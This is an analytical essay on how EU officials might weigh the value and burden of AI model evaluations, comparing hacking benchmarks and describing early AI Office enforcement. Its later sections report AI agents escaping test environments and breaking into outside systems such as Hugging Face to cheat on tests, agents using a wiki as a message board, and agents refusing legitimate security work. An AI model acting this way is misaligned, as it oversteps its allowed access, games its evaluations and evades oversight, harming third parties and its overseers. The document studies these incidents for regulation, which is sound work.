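A test can be suitable and necessary and still be too burdensome for a regulator to require. Two thousand hours of red-teaming, at a cost of $300,000, may reveal more about a safeguard than any cheaper test, but that is a lot to spend if the safeguard protects against a small risk. The balancing step identifies such demands. Mougan and colleagues would reject a demand only if there is a "manifest imbalance" between the evaluation's burden and its informational value, so a demand stands if the burden exceeds the value only slightly.

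That rule helps a court more than an official, who still has to choose among the tests that satisfy it. Mougan and colleagues suggest considering how risky the model appears to be and how much the developer can bear. They leave the weighing to judgment and ask researchers to develop metrics for it. Decision theory already has a suitable metric, the value of information.

### How risky does the model appear?

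Evaluators should choose an evaluation based on their latest estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and on how confident they are in that estimate. A test that was excessive in March may be reasonable in June if a light test has since given a worrying result. Mougan and colleagues suggest that evaluators who don't yet have an estimate rely on early signs, such as the model's training data, how the developer built it, whether anyone can download it and how many people will use it. A downloadable model trained on a large collection of virology papers would justify more biological testing than a model of the same size that was trained mainly on computer code and runs only on its developer's servers.

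Developers who have signed the Code of Practice must supply such estimates in their reports to the AI Office. The Code, as published by the European Commission, accepts several formats. Its examples include a single word such as "moderate" and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. Officials can use the ranges directly in a calculation, but they would have to guess what "moderate" means.

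### What is a test result worth?

The value of information is the average loss, over many similar cases, that a test avoids because its results change decisions.

The model from the earlier examples has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause €1 billion of harm, and that safeguards cost €50 million and remove the danger completely. The light test costs €10,000, and the heavy test costs €500,000 and never makes a mistake. All these figures are invented.

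Without a test, the choice is between releasing the model as it is, with an expected loss of €100 million, and paying €50 million for safeguards. Safeguards are the better choice, so a test has value only if it brings the expected loss below €50 million.

| Approach | Testing | Safeguards | Expected harm | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, safeguards for every model | €0 | €50m | €0 | €50m |
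| Light test only | €0.01m | €13.5m | €10m | €23.5m |
| Light test, then heavy | €0.145m | €4.5m | €10m | About €14.6m |
| Heavy test at once | €0.5m | €5m | €0 | €5.5m |

If the developer uses only the light test, it adds safeguards to the 27 percent of models that the test flags and misses dangerous models that make up 1 percent of all models. If it then gives the flagged models the heavy test, it can avoid adding safeguards to the harmless ones. But to find the dangerous models that the light test misses, it has to give every model the heavy test.

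Testing in stages costs €355,000 less per model than going straight to the heavy test, but it adds €10 million in expected harm, so saving on tests is a mistake here.

The heavy test is worth €45 million before subtracting its price, because it reduces the other losses from €50 million to €5 million. No test in this example can be worth more, since none can do better than always being right. A manifest imbalance might therefore require a price far above €45 million. If the heavy test cost €50 million, its burden would exceed its value, but not by enough for a developer to be confident of winning in court, whereas at €450 million the developer would have an easy case.

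A less accurate test is worth less, even if it costs the same. In this example, safeguards are worth their cost only if the chance of danger is above 5 percent (€50 million divided by €1 billion). A clean result on the saturated test described earlier would bring the estimated chance of danger just below 5 percent, but very few models would get one, so the test is worth only €350,000, compared with €26.5 million for the light test.

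Mougan and colleagues weigh an evaluation's whole value against its whole burden, which can make an expensive addition seem justified even when it adds little value. Suppose the heavy test misses 1 percent of dangerous models after all, and an extended version costing another €10 million would catch them. The extended test costs €10.5 million in total and is worth €45 million, so it looks balanced. But the extra €10 million avoids less than €1 million in expected losses. Officials can avoid this error by comparing each test with the next lighter one and asking how much value the additional burden adds.

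### How likely must danger be before a heavy test pays?

A break-even point is the value of an uncertain number at which two choices are equally good. When danger is unlikely, the best choice without a test is to release the model without safeguards. If P is the chance of danger, D the harm, S the cost of safeguards and H the cost of the heavy test, the expected loss is P × D without the test and H + P × S with it. The two are equal when:

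P = H / (D − S)

In the example, the heavy test is better than no test once the chance of danger passes €0.5 million divided by €950 million, which is about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 1,900. It remains worthwhile until the chance exceeds 99 percent, when the developer might as well add the safeguards without testing.

At the lower end of that range, where the chance of danger is between about 0.01 and 0.4 percent, testing in stages gives the lowest expected loss, because the light test lets many harmless models skip the heavy one and misses very little harm. Above 0.4 percent, the potential harm is large enough that the developer should go straight to the heavy test, even for a model with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the harm were smaller, testing in stages would make sense for riskier models too. At a 10 percent chance of danger, it becomes the better choice when the harm is below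 about €86 million.

A delay can matter more than the price of the test. Suppose the heavy test delays the release by two weeks and each week costs €5 million, while the light test causes no delay. The break-even point for the heavy test then rises from 0.05 to 1.1 percent. At a 10 percent chance of danger, the heavy test is still better than testing in stages, but its advantage shrinks from about €9 million to less than €2 million. If the delay cost more than €12.5 million, testing in stages would be better. But lost sales probably overstate the cost to society, because some customers buy later or from a competitor.

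The break-even point also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they removed only half of the harm, the break-even point without a delay would double to about 0.1 percent. If they removed less than 5 percent, they would not be worth their cost even for a model known to be dangerous, and the heavy test would be worthless unless officials had another option, such as keeping the model off the market.

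### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

Nobody knows whether a model's chance of being dangerous is 10 percent or 1 percent, and the €1 billion figure for the harm is also a guess. There is no long record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate either number, and putting them in a formula can make them look more precise than they are.

Break-even figures partly answer this, because officials need to know only whether the true value is above or below the break-even figure. The heavy test would be worse than no test only if the estimate of 10 percent were about 190 times too high. Testing in stages would be better than the heavy test only if that estimate were 24 times too high, or if the harm were less than a twelfth of its estimate. A developer and an official can therefore agree on the test even if one puts the chance at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent.

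Both estimates may be wrong at once, so officials should also vary them together. If the chance of danger were 1 percent and the harm €150 million, the heavy test would reduce the expected loss from €1.5 million to €1 million, including the price of the test. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), asks companies for this kind of sensitivity analysis, especially when they use a calculation to argue that a further safety measure isn't worth its cost. The AI Office could ask the same of a developer that calls an evaluation excessive.

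The reply fails when the plausible range includes the break-even point. If experts put the chance of danger anywhere between 0.001 and 1 percent, the calculation does not show whether the €500,000 test is worthwhile. The calculation can also justify almost any test if someone imagines a large enough disaster. For a harm of €1 trillion, the break-even point would be about 1 in 2 million, and few people could show that a risk is smaller than that. Officials therefore need some evidence that the danger is real before calculating.

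### How much can the developer bear?

The calculation leaves out who pays for the test, but Mougan and colleagues argue that officials should weigh the burden relative to the developer's size and capacity. The €500,000 test costs less than an hour's revenue for a company that brings in €5 billion a year, but more than a month's revenue for one that brings in €5 million.

The Code gives some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff under EU law) and to the next size up, known as small mid-caps. According to the European Commission's text, these companies may put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, as far as their size requires. They can make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk where a larger company would use a committee. They may also ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations and monitoring a model after release.

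None of this allows a small company to run a weaker test, which is sensible because a dangerous model from a company of 50 people can do as much harm as one from a company of 5,000. If the model in the example came from a small company, the heavy test would still be worth €45 million to society, even if the company could not afford it. Public money could cover the €500,000, and society would still be far better off than if officials accepted a less reliable test. Many small developers will qualify for lighter testing anyway, because their models are well behind the leading ones and less likely to be dangerous.

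How a developer releases its model also affects the balance. If the developer lets anyone download the model, evidence that arrives after release is worth much less, because the developer can no longer add safeguards. Choosing this kind of release makes earlier testing more valuable, so the developer has a weaker argument for delaying it.

Mougan and colleagues also want officials to consider how far a developer's constraints are "self-inflicted". Suppose a company announces a launch date three weeks away, then objects that a five-week evaluation would force it to postpone. The delay is a real burden, but the company could have avoided most of it by booking the evaluators earlier. Or a developer may have deleted the only version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, and have to train another before testing can begin. If such burdens counted in full, companies could reduce their duties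 by making their models hard to test.

The reason for a constraint should matter too. A developer that lacks evidence because it deleted old user conversations to protect its customers' privacy has a better excuse than one that lacks it because it rushed a launch to beat a competitor. The AI Office could ask whether the developer knew about the testing duty when it made the choice, and whether the choice served any purpose other than speed.

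### Should safety count for more than money?

A test can be worth less to the developer than to the public. Suppose the developer would bear only 2 percent of the harm, or €20 million, through compensation and lost customers. It would then lose less by releasing a model it knew was dangerous than by spending €50 million on safeguards. Because no test result would change its decision, the test has no value to the developer, even if it is worth €45 million to society.

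Counting the harm to everyone corrects for this, but it still treats a euro of harm to the public as equal to a euro of cost to the developer. Geistfeld (2001), in *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money*, argues that when people have not consented to a risk, their safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of those who create the risk. Geistfeld thinks regulators can reconcile this principle with cost-benefit analysis. The argument fits systemic risks well, because the victims of an attack on a power grid may never have used the AI model that helped the attackers.

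EU and British law both lean toward safety, but they do so at different points in the decision.

### The precautionary principle

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets two conditions for acting before anyone has proved harm. Officials must have identified a possible harm, and a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible must still leave the size of the risk uncertain.

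Officials who apply the precautionary principle must still act proportionately. The European Commission says precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk, and officials should compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The comparison should include an economic analysis where possible, but public health carries more weight than economic considerations. Officials also have to treat comparable cases alike and review their measures as the science develops. If the AI Office demanded a biological test from one developer but not from another with a very similar model, it would need an objective reason for the difference.

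The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 EU governments banned it and three other antibiotics, although the EU's scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

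In 2002, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled against Pfizer in case T-13/99, upholding a ban on antibiotic additives. The court's press release appears in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The judges held that authorities may not act on "mere conjecture" and need as thorough a scientific assessment of the risk as the urgency allows. But authorities need not wait for proof, and the final decision belongs to those with political responsibility, not to their scientific advisers.

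Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the court limited this freedom by requiring an authority that departs from its scientific committee's opinion to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Segnana also notes that the judges gave weight to long-term effects because resistance to antibiotics is almost impossible to reverse.

Requiring a developer to test an AI model is much less severe than the ban Pfizer faced. Pfizer lost the EU feed market for its product, while the developer loses some time and money, and the result may clear its model. Evidence strong enough to justify a ban should therefore be more than enough to justify a test. If the AI Office's scientific panel thought the evidence against a model was too weak, the Office could still ask for the test, provided it answered the panel's reasons with its own scientific reasons.

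The rule against conjecture also means officials can't require a test merely because they can imagine a terrible outcome, such as a trillion-euro disaster, that nobody can rule out. They need some scientific sign of a risk, such as the model's results on a light test or the known abilities of a similar model.

The principle fits some AI risks better than others. The Commission's communication covers the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, a scope that easily includes help with biological weapons but not election manipulation. Companies that have signed the Code have less room to object to applying the principle more widely, because the Code's preamble recognises its "important role" for systemic risks in general.

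Authorities can sometimes make a producer prove that its product is safe. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official EU summary, says that they must decide this case by case and cannot require it for all products. No AI model could meet a literal demand for proof, because even a clean result on a good test leaves some chance that the model is dangerous. The AI Office should instead say how low that chance has to be.

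### Gross disproportion

British safety law gives more weight to reducing risk than to avoiding the burden of doing so. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal considered when a safety measure is "reasonably practicable". According to HSE, a company may refuse a practicable measure only if the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

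HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. By those figures, a company may refuse a safety measure for workers only if it costs more than three times its benefits. For the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

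Applying these factors to the heavy test would lower the chance of danger at which it becomes compulsory from 0.05 percent to about 0.026 percent with a factor of 2, and to 0.005 percent with a factor of 10. They would make no difference for the model in the example, whose chance of danger is 10 percent, because they matter only when costs and benefits are fairly close.

HSE also doesn't let companies use a cost-benefit analysis as their only argument for refusing a measure, or to undermine established good practice. The same rules applied to AI would stop a developer from using its own estimates to avoid a test that its competitors routinely run.

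Precaution concerns how much evidence officials need before they act, while gross disproportion concerns how much cost a company must accept once the risk has been estimated. *Precaution, Proportionality, and Cost/Benefit Analysis: False Analogies* (2017) likewise argues that comparisons of American and European regulation focus too narrowly on precaution and should also cover proportionality.

Officials who combine the approaches can count the same caution twice. Suppose their best estimate of the chance of danger is 1 percent, but they raise it to 5 percent to be safe and then accept a burden ten times the benefit. That burden is about 50 times what their best estimate would justify. It would be clearer to calculate with the best estimate and then state separately how much extra weight they give to safety, so that a developer or a judge can see it.

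### Why "as far as possible" is not a useful limit

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required developers to reduce the risks of AI systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this standard unworkable, because a developer can always take one more precaution. A regulator would be taking the same approach if it required every possible test instead of weighing each test's value against its burden.

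They base this partly on experience with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost when reducing risks. After the standard changed, the organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document, so costs still influenced decisions but regulators could no longer see how.

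Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, which they take mainly from the law of negligence. Under this standard, whether a precaution is reasonable depends on how likely and severe the harm is, what the precaution costs and how much less useful it makes the activity. Countries don't set speed limits at 5 km/h, although that would prevent many deaths, because it would make driving much less useful. For an AI evaluation, the loss of usefulness includes what patients lose if a test delays a model that helps doctors, as well as what the developer loses in sales.

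However, they would give risks more weight than costs and resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggest the British rule on gross disproportion as a possible compromise, and argue that it suits AI because many of AI's worst risks are unlikely but very severe. The final Act instead requires developers of such systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible".

Those words apply to high-risk AI systems, but Article 55 raises the same problem for general-purpose models by requiring tests that reflect the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that this phrase can come to mean whatever large companies currently do. They cite a 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If competition leads every major developer to test less, a regulator that relies on common practice will lower its demands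 too.

The main weakness of reasonableness is that people can disagree about how to weigh the factors, and the companies doing the weighing gain from a low estimate of the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this objection and propose that publicly accountable regulators guide these judgments, with advice from the people the risks affect. The AI Office could start by publishing rough ratios of acceptable cost to expected benefit, as HSE does. A developer that thought a test excessive would then know how far it had to show the cost outweighed the benefit.

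## How does the test apply to three evaluations of hacking ability?

Mougan and colleagues apply the three steps to the risk that a malicious user employs an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, three tests in which a model works on software in a closed environment, receives the result and tries again. They support their ranking of the tests with arguments and report no measurements. The papers that introduced the tests contain enough numbers to check much of the ranking.

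### What the three tests measure

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) uses a copy of Nginx, a popular web server, in which the organisers of a US government competition had planted 14 flaws. For each flaw, the model receives the file that contains it and the name of the error it should cause. The model then has up to 15 attempts to write an input that causes that error. Software detects the error, so nobody has to grade the answers. Among OpenAI's models, o1-preview succeeded on 13 of the 14 flaws for $106, o3-mini on 10 for $8, and GPT-4.5 on 7 for $327. Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article with 21 others.

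Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 real flaws in 25 systems, for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw provides three tasks, or 120 in all:

- In Detect, the model gets the code and the running system and has to find a flaw and demonstrate it. A demonstration that works on the flawed version but fails on a repaired one counts as a success.
- In Exploit, the model also gets a report on one flaw and has to show that it can cause a particular harm.
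- In Patch, the model has to repair the flaw without breaking the program.

With up to three attempts per task, the best scores were 12.5 percent on Detect, 67.5 percent on Exploit and 90 percent on Patch. Using the model for all 120 tasks cost between about $80 and $860, assuming the published costs are totals for each kind of task, as the limits on each attempt imply.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects, taken from the records of Google's automated testing service. In the main task, the model gets a project's code, typically almost 390,000 lines, and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words. It has to write an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full set, with 17.9 percent. GPT-5 scored 22 percent on a random subset of 300 tasks, offered as a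 cheaper version. The full set costs about $3,000 to run with extended reasoning switched off.

### Are they suitable?

The table compares the tests on the four criteria for informational value and the two parts of burden. The margins of error use the standard formula for a model that solves half the tasks.

| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Planted flaws; model sees the faulty file | Real flaws in running systems | Real flaws in large projects; model gets a description |
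| Sensitive: best score in the original paper | 93 percent | 12.5, 67.5 and 90 percent | 22 percent |
| Specific | Triggering a flaw in a given file | Detect fits the risk closely; Patch measures defence | Reproducing a known flaw |
| Rigorous: margin of error | ±27 points | ±16 points for each kind of task | ±3 points, or ±6 with 300 tasks |
| Interference with the business | Queries only | Queries only | Queries only |
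| Resources: use of the model | About $1 to $327 | About $80 to $860 | About $3,000 |

Mougan and colleagues treat all three as candidates because they presume that a test is sensitive and rigorous unless early evidence suggests otherwise. But when their article appeared in February 2026, the HonestCyberEval paper already contained such evidence. A 2024 model had solved 13 of the 14 tasks, which left almost no room to measure stronger models. HonestCyberEval was therefore a doubtful choice for testing a leading model, though it could still distinguish between weaker ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, solved only one task.

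Its small size is a problem too. OpenAI's o1 solved nine of the flaws, four fewer than o1-preview, and with 14 tasks a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The margin of error also understates the true uncertainty, because all 14 flaws are in one program. A model that does well on Nginx may do worse on other software.

CyberGym is far more precise, but it fits the risk less well than its size suggests. Mougan and colleagues credit it with highly realistic tests of the whole path from discovery to exploitation. In the main task, however, the model is given a description of what kind of flaw to look for and roughly where, which the attacker in their scenario would not have. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5 percent of the flaws. Causing a crash is also easier than gaining control of a program, and Wang and colleagues list tests of exploitation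 as future work.

Some of the same researchers have since built a broader test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It covers finding, demonstrating and repairing flaws, using 920 flaws in 139 projects. The researchers say that existing evaluations don't cover that whole sequence.

BountyBench's Detect task comes closest to the scenario, because the model has to find the flaw itself and show that it matters. But with only 40 tasks, the result is imprecise. The best agent succeeded on 5, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23 percent. An official who cares most about unknown flaws would have to choose between this test and a more precise one that measures a related skill.

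### Is each one necessary?

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method is necessary at its own level of informational value, meaning that each is on the Pareto frontier. HonestCyberEval is cheap and simple to run. BountyBench is more realistic and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and "appears to be the most expensive".

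Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took all three tests, which allows a rough check, though the settings differed and the CyberGym cost is the general figure for a full run.

| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71 percent | Detect 5, Exploit 67.5, Patch 60 percent | 12 percent |
| Total cost | $41 | $332 | About $3,000 |
| Cost per task | $2.95 | $2.77 | About $2 |

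CyberGym is expensive only because it has so many tasks. For the $41 that HonestCyberEval cost, a developer could run about 20 CyberGym tasks chosen at random. These would be more realistic than HonestCyberEval's tasks, and the margin of error would be 22 points instead of 27. Judged only on realism, margin of error and price, HonestCyberEval would therefore not be necessary.

HonestCyberEval could stay on the frontier because it is easier than CyberGym and may be quicker to set up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve two or three of the 20 CyberGym tasks and a model half as good would solve one, so the scores would hardly distinguish them. Installing a benchmark can take a week of work, priced earlier at $6,000, which is more than it costs to run any of these tests. If HonestCyberEval takes a day to install and CyberGym a week, HonestCyberEval is much cheaper overall. Mougan and colleagues give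 no figures for set-up time, although it may decide whether HonestCyberEval stays on the frontier.

None of the three tests requires access to a model's internal workings, so they don't differ in how much they interfere with the developer's business. But all three work best on a version of the model that does not refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that two OpenAI agents refused legitimate work on safety grounds in 11 and 14 percent of cases.

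### Which one strikes the right balance?

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. They don't settle on one test, because the choice depends on the model and on evidence outside their example.

For a leading developer, the sums are too small for this order to matter much. Even at the highest costs in the table, running all three tests costs about $4,200, roughly a ninth of the cost of the hacking evaluation priced earlier. Skipping CyberGym saves $3,000 on a model that may have cost $80 million to train. Staff time is the larger expense, and a developer that has to install CyberGym anyway saves no staff time by installing HonestCyberEval first.

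Failing all 14 tasks in HonestCyberEval would also leave a lot of doubt, because the model's true success rate could still be as high as 19 percent. Failing all 300 tasks in the smaller version of CyberGym would rule out a rate above 1 percent, and running them would cost about $600.

In both cases, the failures have to reflect a lack of skill. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only 2.5 percent of CyberGym's tasks, but Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation. A regulator that relied on the score alone would have mistaken a fault in the test set-up for a lack of skill.

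Starting with HonestCyberEval makes more sense for a small developer whose model is well behind the leading models, or for quick checks during training, because the light test is likely to be enough in those cases.

### How the verdict on CyberGym expired

On 7 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the *Science* article appeared, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Later models scored only slightly higher. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 83.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

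A model that scores 85 percent on CyberGym may have much less than 15 points of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls the test "essentially saturated". About 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described, and leading models can crash the program at least 95 percent of the time if any flaw counts. Some failures are therefore cases where the model crashed the program using a different flaw.

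The saturation hid a real difference between models. Mythos Preview scored only 1.3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. But when Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Newer and harder tests of exploitation accounted for much of the gap. An official who relied on CyberGym alone would have concluded that the two models posed about the same risk.

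By April, then, CyberGym could no longer measure the limits of a leading model's hacking ability. It can still be suitable for a weaker model. Anthropic includes it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, but not among the five hacking benchmarks it reports for the more capable Claude Opus 5.

HonestCyberEval and BountyBench were not among the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined. Scores on HonestCyberEval had almost no room to rise at publication, and the best Patch score on BountyBench was already 90 percent. Detect, where the best score started at 12.5 percent, probably stayed useful for longer.

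### What evaluators use now

Developers have moved to harder tests, but models have already saturated some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, says the company retired two older hacking tests because models had saturated them, and adopted four public benchmarks instead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on one of the four, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. It also solved 99.2 percent of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, when it had four attempts at each.

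Part of Astra's ExploitBench score may reflect memory of published flaws. The benchmark consists of 41 past flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and used that. In response, OpenAI built a new set of 20 flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model can't remember these flaws, but with only 20 tasks, the margin of error is 22 points. Newly published flaws are scarce, so a regulator that insists on them has to accept a less precise score.

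ExploitGym is larger and harder. The model gets a known flaw and has to use it to run its own code on the target. OpenAI used 869 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent, according to Machine Heart. But ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this kind of attack, so the model had already solved roughly three-fifths of the solvable tasks.

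None of this measures whether a model can find a flaw that nobody knows about, which is half of the risk in the *Science* article. In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. FrontierCyber, a set of tests from the security company Irregular, helps to fill that gap. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models are given a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, on current phones, databases and other real systems. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look.

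In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model, solved 34 (15 percent). The gap is much too large to be due to chance. Neither model solved any of the challenges Irregular had rated hardest.

The difficulty ratings need more checking. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the "easy" challenges, 15 percent of the "medium" ones and 17 percent of the "hard" ones, so the ratings did not predict how well that model would do. Irregular estimates difficulty before anyone knows how a challenge can be solved, and says that individual estimates can be wrong. Until the ratings improve, an official should rely on a model's total score, not the difficulty level it has reached.

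FrontierCyber also makes it harder to compare models over time. The systems change as companies repair them, so Irregular warns that results are comparable only if the models took the same version of the test at the same time. To show that a new model is no more dangerous than last year's, a developer would have to retest the old model alongside it.

### An up-to-date choice

For the risk in the *Science* article, a sensible set of tests in December 2026 might look like this:

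| Level | Evaluation | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | CyberGym, 300 tasks | Whether a weaker model lacks the basic skill | Can't separate leading models |
| Medium | ExploitGym, plus recently published flaws | Whether the model can turn a known flaw into an attack | Doesn't test discovery |
| Heavy | Open-ended tests on current systems, such as FrontierCyber | Whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws | Hard to compare over time |
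| Heaviest | Expert-supervised attempts on well-protected software | Whether strong defences stop the model | Very few targets |

In a year, CyberGym has gone from the heaviest of three tests to the lightest of four. Evaluators should skip it for leading models, because the result is almost certain in advance.

This table omits simulated company networks because they mostly measure a different risk. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that such simulations should be a core part of risk evaluation, and they show how far a model can get once it is inside a network. That matters for an attack on a power company but reveals little about a model's ability to find flaws in open-source code. Models are also approaching the top score on these simulations. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that Claude Mythos was the first to complete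 all of AISI's, although Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of them in only three of ten attempts.

The heaviest level of testing can change the conclusion. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had the model attack a well-protected browser, with access to the source code, the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 it broke into the official release. It also broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a regulator that relied only on Irregular's tests would have underestimated the model. If one expert supervised all 53 hours at $150 an hour, the expert's time cost about $8,000, not counting computing power.

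Tests at this level can themselves do harm, which the comparison in the *Science* article leaves out. OpenAI reports that AI agents taking ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and the version of ExploitGym it now uses keeps the model offline throughout. Officials who require a heavy hacking test should count such containment as part of its cost, and should not accept a cheaper set-up without it.

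They also need to ask whether the result would still change anything. OpenAI has already concluded that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for hacking, the level at which its rules require the strongest safeguards. Testing those safeguards would probably be more useful than another test of the model's abilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, which leaves about one in twelve for the company's other defences to stop.

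The AI Office could avoid relying on outdated tests by setting an end date whenever it judges a test suitable. A test might stay on its list for six months or until a leading model reaches 70 percent of the highest achievable score, whichever comes first. Under that rule, CyberGym would already be off the list for leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent on it, which is 70 percent of what is achievable because 5 percent of the tasks are too vague to count.

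## How is the AI Office using its powers, and who thinks it asks too much or too little?

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had announced no fines and no model evaluations under Article 92, so the Office has not yet had to defend its choice of a test. So far it has asked questions, and its critics disagree mainly about what it should do with the answers.

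### The first requests for information

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Other reports are compatible with this but give later dates, because they describe when the news became public. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the Commission's public confirmation to 1 September.

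The Commission has not named the companies, so it is harder to establish which requests each one received. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who put the total at more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives the same number for the copyright questions alone and treats the safety questions as a separate request to some of the most advanced developers. Mätzler likewise says that only developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Well under 30 companies may therefore have had to explain their safety practices.

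Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

None of these questions requires a test, and answering them takes a developer little work compared with an evaluation. A company that ignores the request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. But the question about outside evaluators suggests that the Office will compare how much access companies give them. Mätzler concludes that the Office now expects developers to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, written their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

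Virkkunen said the Office did not write to some developers because it was already in close contact with them. This is proportionate, since there is little point in making a company formally repeat what it has already explained. But the Commission doesn't publish what companies say in its compliance dialogues, so outsiders can learn the least about the most cooperative companies.

### After the hacking incidents

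The leading companies soon became part of the formal process. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did so to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Officials quoted in a Reuters report on Euronext said both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

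On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the statement and describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission has an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code can require new testing after one.

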